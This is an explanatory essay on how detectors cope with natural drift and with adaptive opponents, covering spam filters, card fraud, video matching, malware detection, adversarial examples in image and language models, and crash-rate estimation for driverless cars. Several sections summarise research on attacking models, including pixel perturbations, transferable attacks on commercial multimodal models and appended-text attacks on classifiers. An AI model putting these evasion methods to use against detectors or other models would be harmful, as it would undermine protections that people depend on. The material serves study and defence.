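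To imitate natural drift, the researchers also trained the filters on the linguistics messages and tested them on a separate collection, whose genuine messages were about conferences and jobs. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection. A change of subject matter therefore barely hurt a filter that twenty well-chosen words could defeat completely. Dalvi and colleagues explained that existing methods for coping with drift were not enough because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier, and that response is what distinguishes $P_f$ from $P$.

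Their spammer, however, is unrealistically well informed. He knows the score of every word, and the filter is built using his costs and the assumption that he will pick the lowest-cost disguise. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the assumption of perfect knowledge and studied an attacker who has to reverse-engineer the filter. Real spammers had much less information. According to the website 150sec, their early attacks were largely blind because messages disappeared, with no reliable sign of which tricks were working.

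When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, the two sides never settled. The spammer added the most innocent words, the filter learned that those words now appeared in spam, and he switched to others. Once the old words became rare in spam, the filter began to count them as innocent again, so he went back to them. This is a problem for Gigerenzer's advice to favour recent evidence, because a spammer can reuse old tricks against a filter that learns only from the latest round.

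### What keeps spam out of Gmail

Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day, according to Google's *Our fight against fraud*. At that rate, up to about 15 million unwanted messages a day get through. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*), so the average user would receive one every five or six months. The real number of misses is probably higher, since Google can count only those it learns about.

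Google gave the same percentage in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The filter has kept pace because Google keeps changing it. That year, RETVec, a system that tolerates typos and lookalike characters, replaced the part of the filter that converts text into numbers. Google (2023) reported that this raised spam detection by 38% and cut the false alarm rate by 19.4%. The 38% must refer to one component or one kind of spam, because a filter that already stops 99.9% of spam cannot catch 38% more.

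In 2024, Google added a language model that blocked 20% more spam. The model and other new features helped reduce the scams that users reported in the first month of the holiday season by 35% from the year before. But Wen, who manages products at Google, wrote that a second wave usually comes later in the season "as attackers adjust and try new things", which suggests that spammers can adapt within weeks.

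Wording is the easiest part of a message to change, so Gmail also relies on many other signals. Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists the sender's IP address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and what users do with the message, such as marking it as spam. A spammer can still test a message by sending it to his own account, but reaching that inbox is weak evidence that the message will keep getting through once thousands of recipients start reporting it.

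Authentication shows that a message comes from the domain it names. A dishonest sender can still pass the check, but it ties his messages to a domain that can acquire a bad reputation, and he then has to get a new one. From February 2024, Google required authentication from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. It slows down bulk mail that fails the check, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. The number of unauthenticated messages fell by 65%, or 265 billion over the year, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Honest companies that started to authenticate their newsletters would also have reduced the count, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems.

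In August 2026 Microsoft announced that organisations on a free trial could write to only 500 outside recipients a day instead of 5,000, and that accounts less than 31 days old would get a tenth of their normal quota, according to Unspam's *Email Deliverability News 2026* (2026). A spammer who wants to send the same amount through trial accounts now needs ten times as many accounts. But spammers also fake engagement, which can make unwanted mail look as if people want to read it. In September 2026 the company Validity published a blocklist of more than a million domains that do this.

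### Chip cards and the move online

Card fraudsters get much better feedback than spammers because they learn at once whether a payment has gone through. They can use that feedback to work out what a detector flags. *Adversarial classification* gives the example of fraudsters who find that one huge transaction attracts attention and make many smaller ones instead.

British banks began introducing chip and PIN in October 2003. The chip was much harder to copy than the magnetic stripe, and the PIN made stolen cards less useful in shops. Remote fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card details online, by phone or by post, was already rising. It grew by 29% between the first half of 2004 and the first half of 2005, and the banks' payments association said chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK*.

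The table combines industry figures from Electronic Payments International, PYMNTS, Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

| Year | Losses from counterfeit UK cards | Losses from remote fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7 million | £150.8 million |
| 2006 | £98.6 million | £212.7 million |
| 2008 | £169.8 million | £328.4 million |
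| 2010 | £47.6 million | £226.9 million |
| 2012 | £42.1 million | £245.8 million |
| 2016 | £36.9 million | £432.3 million |
| 2025 | £4.7 million | £423.5 million |

Counterfeit card fraud in Britain fell at first and then rose to a new peak in 2008, even though chip and PIN had become mandatory in 2005. British cards still had a magnetic stripe, so criminals could copy it and use the fake card in a country without chip terminals. Fraud abroad nearly doubled in two years, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*. Counterfeiting began its lasting decline only when more countries installed chip terminals, and by 2025 losses were 97% below their peak.

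These figures don't prove that the same criminals moved online, because honest people were also shopping online more. In the United States, chip payments rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of the value of in-person card payments between 2015 and 2016. In-person fraud fell from $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Total card fraud per $10,000 spent barely changed, going from $13.55 to $13.45. Online shopping grew in the US too, but one kind of fraud fell while the other rose within a single year, as we would expect if many fraudsters had switched.

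Remote fraud in Britain fell for a few years after 2008, and banks credited a new password check for online purchases. But Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, points out that some banks changed their terms at the same time to make customers liable for payments that passed the check. The published figures left out losses that banks refused to refund, so some of the improvement may have come from shifting losses to customers.

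### When the customer makes the payment

Banks later added one-time passcodes, which customers receive by phone and enter to approve a purchase. Criminals responded by tricking people into giving them the codes. UK Finance, which represents the British banking industry, reports a record 3.2 million cases of remote card fraud in 2025. But the average loss per case had fallen from £300 to £132 in about a decade, so criminals needed more than twice as many cases to steal the same amount. UK Finance gives the new checks some of the credit for the fall.

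Other fraudsters persuade the customer to send the money, which UK Finance calls authorised fraud. Losses from it rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5% to £703.4 million. This change is a serious problem for a bank's detector because the customer makes the payment herself, from her own phone with her own password, and the first payment may be a small sum that looks normal. A thief with a stolen card has to imitate her and may buy something she never would.

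The same thing has happened within authorised fraud. In one kind, a victim means to pay her solicitor but receives false account details from a criminal. Banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the account, and can warn her if it doesn't. Scams that redirect a payment like this fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. A name check doesn't help a victim who has been talking to a fake investment adviser for months and intends to pay him. Losses from scams in which the intended recipient is the criminal rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million. Some of these scams began years earlier. Victims can take that long to realise what has happened, so a bank may also wait years for the examples it needs to train a detector.

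American figures support the same conclusion. The FBI received just over a million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Investment scams accounted for $8.6 billion and card and cheque fraud for $282 million, according to a brochure from IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. These figures exaggerate the difference, because people whose bank refunds a card payment have little reason to complain to the FBI. The Federal Reserve counted $7.5 billion of card fraud in 2016.

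The FBI's report had a section on AI for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. Scammers used cloned voices, fake profiles and videos of public figures. The FBI linked $632 million in investment scam losses to AI, but it said its AI figures might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them.

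### The pandemic in the same figures

The COVID-19 pandemic also changed how people paid. Lockdowns closed shops in 2020, and people who had nearly always paid in person began to buy groceries and furniture online. A fraud model that compares each payment with the customer's habits could then flag millions of honest payments as unusual. This was a natural distribution shift, because people would have stayed at home whichever model their bank used.

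The British fraud figures show some of the disruption. Cases involving lost or stolen cards fell by 30% between 2019 and 2020, from about 460,000 to 322,000, while cases of remote card fraud rose by 12%. The figures count successful frauds but not the genuine payments that banks wrongly stopped, so they can't show how badly the models performed.

Fraudsters also took advantage of the new conditions. Losses from authorised fraud rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £583.2 million in 2021, which is still the highest annual figure. A bank looking at its error rate in those years would have struggled to tell whether customers had changed their habits or criminals had changed their methods. The difference matters because the bank could relearn its customers' habits from a few months of new data and expect them to stay roughly the same until the next lockdown or reopening, while criminals would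 adapt to the retrained model.

### Copies of the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. By chance, Facebook's systems failed to recognise the broadcast. They then had trouble recognising copies of it, partly because people were trying to evade detection.

Rosen (2019) explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that Facebook's detector needed thousands of examples to learn to recognise a kind of video, and videos like the live broadcast of that attack were rare. A more sensitive detector would have flagged many live streams of video games, which can look similar, and Facebook's reviewers might then have missed a real attack among them. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. The gunman presumably wanted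 an audience, but there is no sign that he designed the footage to get past Facebook's software, so for the detector the broadcast was a case from the natural long tail.

Once Facebook knew about the video, it could compare new uploads with the original. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. The matching system therefore missed at least a fifth of the copies at first. It missed so many because there were many versions of the video, and Facebook eventually found over 800 that were visibly different.

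Rosen, a vice president at Facebook, described two groups behind these versions. One group worked together to upload edited copies "designed to defeat our detection". They wanted the video to spread, and they could see whether a copy stayed up. A much broader group filmed their television, recorded their screen or cut the video to fit a news report, and unintentionally made it harder to match. Some of them were curious, and others wanted to condemn the attack. By the $P$ versus $P_f$ test, only the edits aimed at the matching system were adversarial. Rosen did not say how many versions came from each group, and Facebook may not have been able to tell.

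Facebook responded by matching the soundtrack as well, which caught copies whose picture had changed too much to match. This works well on copies made by filming a television, because the person filming has no reason to alter the sound. Someone trying to evade detection can alter the sound too, although each change makes the video a little worse for the audience he wants to reach.

### Coded words and scam adverts

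People posting abuse or scam adverts can often see quickly whether a filter has stopped them. They can then misspell a word or replace some letters with similar-looking characters, so that people can still read it but a filter may not recognise it. This affects YouTube comments as well as email, according to The Hacker News' *Google Unveils RETVec*. Systems like RETVec help by representing the altered word with nearly the same numbers as the original.

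It helps much less when people use a different word. Social media users write "unalive" for "kill", and a group can agree to use any innocent word as code. The filter then has to infer the meaning from context, and blocking the word would also block people who use it in the ordinary way. Many people who write in code are not hostile. Someone who wants to talk about a friend's suicide may choose "unalive" only because she fears a filter would hide her post.

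Platforms can check an advert's advertiser as well as its words. According to heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025*, Google blocked or removed over 8.3 billion adverts that year and blocked around 25 million advertiser accounts, using signals such as account age and campaign patterns. Of these adverts, 602 million were linked to scams. Google says it caught over 99% of adverts that broke its rules before anyone saw them.

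One per cent of 8.3 billion is 83 million, and scammers need only a few to reach the right people. UK Finance says that 66% of authorised fraud in Britain starts online. It also tested with an unnamed major platform whether sharing intelligence would improve advert screening. Detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%, so the platform had been missing many of them.

### How quickly do detectors decay?

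Researchers can estimate how quickly a detector gets worse by training it on old data and testing it on later data. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) did this for malware over 14 months. It compared a detector trained only on the first three months with one retrained every month. In the last two months, the old detector caught 96.2% of malware and the retrained one caught 99.5%, so the old detector missed more than seven times as much.

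Most of the trouble came from new families of malware, groups of related programs absent from the training data. Their share of each month's malware rose from 1.3% to 18%, and the old detector caught between 70% and 96% of them, compared with 97% to 99% of familiar ones. False alarms also increased. The researchers had set the detector to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but in two of the months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%. A standard measure of overall accuracy barely changed, so a company that watched only that measure would have missed both problems.

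Some malware generates long lists of web addresses so that it can still contact its operators if the authorities block a few. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors for these addresses and found that models trained on 2023 data missed few at first but got rapidly worse within one or two years. The paper concludes that yearly retraining brings short-lived improvements at best.

How often to retrain also depends on the resources it requires. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) compared detectors that were never updated, retrained at every interval, or retrained only when a statistical test found that the malware had changed. Those that were never updated did relatively poorly. Retraining only when the test found a change took about 40% less retraining than doing so at every interval, although the researchers did not expect it to be more accurate.

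The evidence from payment fraud is less clear. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, divided a set of card transactions by date and trained a detector to flag unusual transactions without knowing which were fraudulent. Its F1 score, which combines how much fraud it catches with what share of its alarms are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four later periods. Retraining raised the final score only to 0.22. A detector trained on labelled examples of fraud showed no significant decline over the same periods. More than half of the transactions' measured features had changed, but the link between those features and fraud had stayed about the same. Some of the first detector's decline may also have come from a lower fraud rate, because a larger share of alarms are false when fraud is rarer.

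Falling scores on newer data can also mean that the task has become harder for any model. *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026) reports that a phishing detector caught 86.3% of phishing in 2016 data, 83.1% in 2019 data and 78.4% in 2021 data. The researchers ran these baseline tests on each dataset before introducing drift, so the results suggest that phishing became harder to detect, not that an old model had become outdated.

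All these studies replayed recorded data, so nobody could respond to the detectors they tested. The criminals who wrote the malware were adapting to antivirus products in general, and the rest of the change came from new software, new customers and other causes unrelated to detection. A detector that criminals are studying could fail much faster. In Dalvi's experiment, a single move by the spammer raised the share of spam that got through from 20% to 100%.

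### Do opponents ever run out of moves?

One reading of this history is that opponents always find something new. Fraudsters went from copying cards to stealing card details, then to tricking people into revealing passcodes, and then to persuading customers to make payments themselves. In 2026 the security industry acted against Tycoon 2FA, a phishing kit that criminals could pay to use, but the volume of phishing remained high, according to Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues had described spam filtering as a never-ending game.

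The other reading is that defenders contained spam by making each attempt more expensive. An opponent with endless possible moves can still give up if they aren't profitable, as the earlier calculation of search costs showed. Bulk spammers earn very little per message, so having to keep replacing accounts and domains hurts them badly. Card fraud fits this reading too. Losses on British cards fell from 0.14% of spending in 2004 to 0.057% in 2025, even though criminals changed their methods several times.

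The chip also made a whole class of attack useless wherever shops had the right terminal, whereas Dalvi's filter had to anticipate each disguise and KataGo's training covered one ring at a time. The chip isn't a learned model, which bears on whether simple rules do better against opponents. Criminals still had other ways to steal, but they never again found a cheap way to profit from counterfeit cards.

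Neither reading holds everywhere, and which one holds seems to depend largely on how much a success is worth to the attacker. In Britain in 2025, the average card fraud brought in £158, while the average authorised fraud, in which the victim is persuaded to pay, brought in about £2,300. A scammer who expects that much has reason to spend weeks on one victim, and a limit on new email accounts won't stop them. The total value of payment fraud in Britain rose by only 6% between 2020 and 2025, less than prices did, but the number of cases rose by a third and the money shifted towards authorised fraud.

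How well attackers are contained also depends on which parts of their work stay expensive or slow. Language models make it easy to reword a message, which does little to help a spammer whose domain already has a bad reputation. They could help a romance or investment scammer much more, because most of his work is talking to each victim. The FBI's 4% figure suggests that this help had not yet changed the totals much in 2025, unless most victims of AI-assisted scams did not know AI was involved.

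## Does protection against one kind of novelty carry over to the other?

A bank's fraud detector has to cope with customers who change their habits and with criminals who change their methods. The bank would save a lot of work if protection against one also worked against the other. Researchers have studied this question mostly with models that label photographs, because they can alter a photograph precisely and anyone can check the right label by looking.

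Much of this work uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. An attacker might start with a photograph of a panda that the model labels correctly. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether brightening or darkening it slightly would push the model towards a wrong answer, then changes every pixel that way and repeats the calculation on the new image. After enough steps, the model labels the picture a poodle, although a person still sees the same panda.

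The most common defence is adversarial training. Developers repeatedly attack their own model during training and add the altered images, with the correct labels, to the training data.

### The case that the two problems are one

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues on geometric grounds that a model's errors on adversarial examples and on randomly corrupted images are the same phenomenon. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Random noise moves the point in a random direction, and nearly all the noisy versions land close to the surface of a sphere centered on the original.

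Suppose a plane separates the images the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The plane slices a cap off the sphere. The cap's share of the surface is the model's error rate under noise, and the distance from the centre to the plane is how far an attacker has to move the image.

On an ordinary ball, a plane that cuts off 1% of the surface lies almost at the edge. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, so a plane that cuts off 1% passes very near the centre. This is because random changes mostly cancel out, with some pixels pushing the model towards the error and others pushing it away. An attacker makes every change push towards the error, so a much smaller total change is enough.

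If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the numbers and causes an error with probability $\mu$, the distance to the plane is

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.54. If 1% of the noisy versions fool the model, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer.

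The boundaries of real neural networks aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on several networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and then searched for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to what a flat boundary would give. For example, the model labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and they found one at 0.189. The noise had moved the image by about 31.

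They also applied a theorem that holds for any model, whatever the shape of its boundary. If a model gets a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy versions of an image wrong, at least half of them lie within a distance of $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from an error. This typical distance is greatest when the boundary is flat. Developers therefore can't protect noisy images against small deliberate changes unless they make errors under random noise extremely rare.

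The training results partly support the idea of a single problem. Adversarial training helped models handle random noise, and training on noisy images made them somewhat more resistant to attacks. But the benefit did not extend to every kind of corruption. The table shows how training with random noise changed a model's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Change to the photograph | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training with noise |
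|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Blur, as if through glass | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Adversarial training had the same weakness. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe change in contrast, an adversarially trained model was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary model. Fog and poor contrast are much closer than random noise to what a driverless car's cameras record in bad weather, so the link that Ford and colleagues found is strongest for random noise, the least natural kind of chance variation.

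### The case that they are separate

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise, simulated weather and adversarial attacks. Others were natural and used unaltered photographs, such as a new set that researchers had collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

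A better model usually does better on both the old photographs and the new ones, so comparing accuracy on the new ones alone would be misleading. Suppose that one model drops from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new photographs, but it has lost much more. Taori and colleagues therefore measured a model's "effective robustness",

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

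where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are its accuracy on the old and new photographs, and $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new ones that ordinary models with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$ achieve. A positive $\rho$ means that the model copes with the change better than its general quality would predict.

Resistance to attack barely predicted effective robustness on the repeated ImageNet collection (correlation −0.05), and resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur predicted it only weakly (0.24). Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, a model trained on 300 million extra images reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

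There were exceptions. One test scored each model on whichever of about 20 neighbouring video frames it handled worst. Adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. That makes sense, because picking the worst frame is a small search for the model's errors, and the frames look nearly identical to a person. But adversarial training had also reduced these models' general accuracy, and they still scored 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than comparable models without it. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained model did beat its ordinary counterpart, by 5.7 points.

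Taori and colleagues also used ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that its creators chose because the model ResNet-50 got them wrong. Weaker models did little better than guessing. Among stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. In the notation of $P_f$, the creators searched for the errors of one model $f$, and a better model $g$ did not share most of them. A real opponent would have searched again for the errors of $g$.

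An experiment with language models gave similar results. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) showed people short passages from Wikipedia and asked them to write five questions about each. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. Two groups earned a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled a particular model, and the third wrote questions without trying to fool a model. The study involved 984 workers and took seven months.

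The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from the different groups. Training on the adversarial questions usually helped the models on older sets of questions that people had written to fool a model. On the hardest of those sets, the RoBERTa model gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled another model, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions.

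On 12 other sets of questions, from fields including news and biomedicine, the result was mostly the opposite. Training BERT, another model, on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training it on adversarial ones on nine of the 12 sets, and the difference was more than ten points on six of them. One exception was a set that was also written to defeat models. Adding the adversarial questions to the original training data, instead of training on them alone, reduced the disadvantage but did not remove it.

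The bonus had changed what people asked about. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of those written to fool BERT needed arithmetic or counting, compared with seven of those written without a model to compete against. Questions about dates and people were rarer when writers were trying to fool BERT, probably because BERT answered them well. The writers had found BERT's weak points, and a model trained on their questions learned too little about other kinds of questions. Their questions came from $P_f$, while most of the 12 test sets were closer to $P$.

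These two studies don't refute Ford and colleagues, who compared attacks with noise and similar corruptions, not with new photographs or new subjects. Together, the results suggest that protection carries over when the natural change resembles the attack, as random noise does, and otherwise helps little or does harm.

### What larger models and broader data changed

The models in those three studies were small by current standards, and most of the image models had learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Newer models learn from billions of images and handle natural changes much better, partly because those changes are now familiar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web images already include plenty of blur, noise and compression, so the standard test of corrupted images is no longer unfamiliar. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested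 the role of familiarity directly by training one version of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, on photographs alone. On most tests with drawings and other renditions, this version reached only about 40% of the corrected accuracy of one trained on the same amount of mixed data.

Familiarity with a distortion does not fully explain how well models handle it. Li and colleagues invented six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The best of the 58 models they tested matched or beat the best of 19 human observers. Earlier models had usually done worse than people on unfamiliar distortions.

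But more data alone brings only a modest gain. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate 13.4 points lower. The paper's formula for data alone predicts that going from the smallest training set to the largest would reduce failures from about 36% to 23%. This may overstate the effect of data, because models with more data also tended to be larger. Despite the paper's title, most of its "attacks" were fixed changes, such as overlaid patterns, that did not depend on the model being tested, so by the $P$ versus $P_f$ test these results are about chance variation.

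Recent models remain vulnerable when someone does search for errors. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes attacks that alter one picture so that a model describes it as another. The attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attackers could not inspect these models' internals, and relied on alterations that carry over from one model to another.

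That figure depends on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that under a much stricter standard, a similarity score of at least 0.9, a similar attack succeeded between 3% and 15% of the time against slightly older models from the same three companies. Letting the models reason before answering made no consistent difference. The rate fell from 3.8% to 3.3% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 12.1% to 15% for Claude Opus 4.6. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) did find some progress, with small GPT-5 models resisting altered inputs better than small GPT-4.1 models.

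Size alone does not reliably protect language models either. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models of very different sizes on tasks that included spotting spam. Their attacks added a few words or word fragments to the end of each text. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a much larger one less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model over 50 times the size of another was easier to fool, although even the smallest model labelled at least 98% of unaltered messages correctly.

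Adversarial training helped, and larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from it. But when attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker gained at every model size tested. That advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually take less compute than attack.

Another possible defence is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that this made many attacks on two OpenAI models fail more often, and some fail almost always, without any adversarial training. There were important exceptions, so longer reasoning is not a general protection that works regardless of the type of attack. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that it consistently made models less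 robust when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust and the attacked inputs resemble its training data.

Newer evidence also confirms that protecting a model against attacks can worsen its performance on natural images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP did worse than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A's naturally difficult photographs. They also did worse on pictures of objects with misleading labels stuck to them, a simple attack that doesn't involve tiny changes to pixels. SigLIP2, a newer model trained on a larger and different dataset, did best in nearly every test.

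Natural change can weaken protection against attacks too. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) examined a version of CLIP adversarially trained on ImageNet. The training made the model much more resistant to attacks on ImageNet photographs, but helped much less against attacks on other image collections that show the same kinds of object in different ways. Adversarial training on varied images and text from the web gave better protection overall. A bank that trains its detector against attacks on last year's payments might likewise lose some of that protection when its customers' habits change.

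Broader data has helped more with natural shifts than with attacks. Adding more kinds of case to the training set reduces the missing mass, the probability of meeting a kind of case that the set lacks, but an attacker can still search for inputs the model has not learned to handle. Developers need to test for both, because a good result on one is only weak evidence of a good result on the other.

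### Using a simulated opponent to find natural failures

Even if training against an opponent doesn't protect a model from rare events, a simulated opponent can help developers find them, because searching for failures is faster than waiting for them to happen by chance. But the raw results overstate the danger, since a tester searching for crashes will see far more of them than real drivers do.

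Importance sampling corrects for this. A tester runs dangerous cases more often than they really occur, then gives each result a weight equal to the case's true probability divided by its probability in the tests. If $P(x)$ is the true probability of case $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability in the tests, the estimated crash rate after $n$ tests is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{crash in test } i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

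Suppose the car ahead of a driverless car brakes very hard on one trip in 10,000, and the driverless car crashes on 10% of those trips and never on others. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 trips. A tester who simulates 1,000 ordinary trips will probably see no hard braking, so she instead makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the tests.

| Kind of trip | True share | Share of tests | Weight of each crash | Crashes in 500 tests | Weighted crashes |
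|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |
| All others | 99.99% | 50% | about 2 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the weighted total of 0.01 crashes by the 1,000 tests gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. She would have needed about five million ordinary trips to see 50 crashes.

The other 500 tests are worth running even though nothing happened in them. If the car had crashed on one of those trips, that crash would have counted as two, and the estimate would have jumped to about one in 500. That estimate would be very unreliable, but the crash would alert the tester to a danger she had not expected. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends mixing ordinary and targeted tests because the tester's idea of where failures lie may be wrong. It also explains a method from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable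 Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) that turns the weighted results into an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level.

Real traffic is harder to test than this example, because a crash may depend on what several drivers do over many seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by simulating traffic from data on how people drive. They trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The rest of the time, the vehicles drove naturally.

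The network could not learn much from ordinary driving, because almost nothing in it leads to a crash. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments and joined the dangerous ones together. In one experiment, this cut 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data never improved.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate a car's crash rate to within about 30%. The figures for natural traffic on the two test tracks are estimates of how many tests ordinary testing would have required, since nobody could put a real car through millions of tests.

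| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway track, with virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track, with virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 |

On the short two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic. After weighting, its crash rates matched those of natural traffic, including the rates for separate types of crash. The trained traffic also gave accurate estimates for a second driving program that it had not trained against.

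A good tester has a different aim from a good attacker, who needs only one failure that works. When Feng and colleagues trained the test traffic on its own latest behaviour, it caused more and more crashes during training, but tests with it underestimated the crash rate. Traffic that keeps repeating the crashes it has learned to cause can miss others that matter on real roads.

The weights are also valid only if nobody is trying to cause the failure. In one of the simulated crashes, three vehicles boxed the car in. That would rarely happen by accident, so it would add almost nothing to the estimated crash rate. But three drivers who wanted a crash, perhaps to claim on insurance, could try it whenever they liked. The search would still help defend against them by exposing the weakness, but the estimated crash rate would not apply.

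### Cases nobody modelled

Importance sampling needs the true probability of each case, which a search cannot provide. Suppose hard braking occurs on one trip in 1,000, but the rate in the tester's data is one in 10,000. Her estimate will be ten times too low, and running more simulated tests will only make her more confident in it.

The method also requires that every possible crash case have some chance of appearing in the tests. If a simulator contains no floods, $q(x)$ is zero for all of them, and no choice of weights can account for them. Feng and colleagues describe driving in six layers but focused on two, the shape of the road and the vehicles moving on it. They left out weather and temporary changes to the road, the layers that contain the San Antonio flood and the freeway construction zones that led to two of Waymo's recalls.

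They suggest adding the missing layers by collecting large amounts of natural data, which brings back the original problem for anything rare. A flood that has happened once in millions of miles gives only a rough idea of how common such floods are, and there is no data for a case that has never happened and that nobody has imagined. Developers can still use records of real driving to estimate how often new kinds of case will come up, but they can't learn that from a simulator, even one whose traffic is designed to make the car crash.

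## Do simple rules do better than complex models against opponents?

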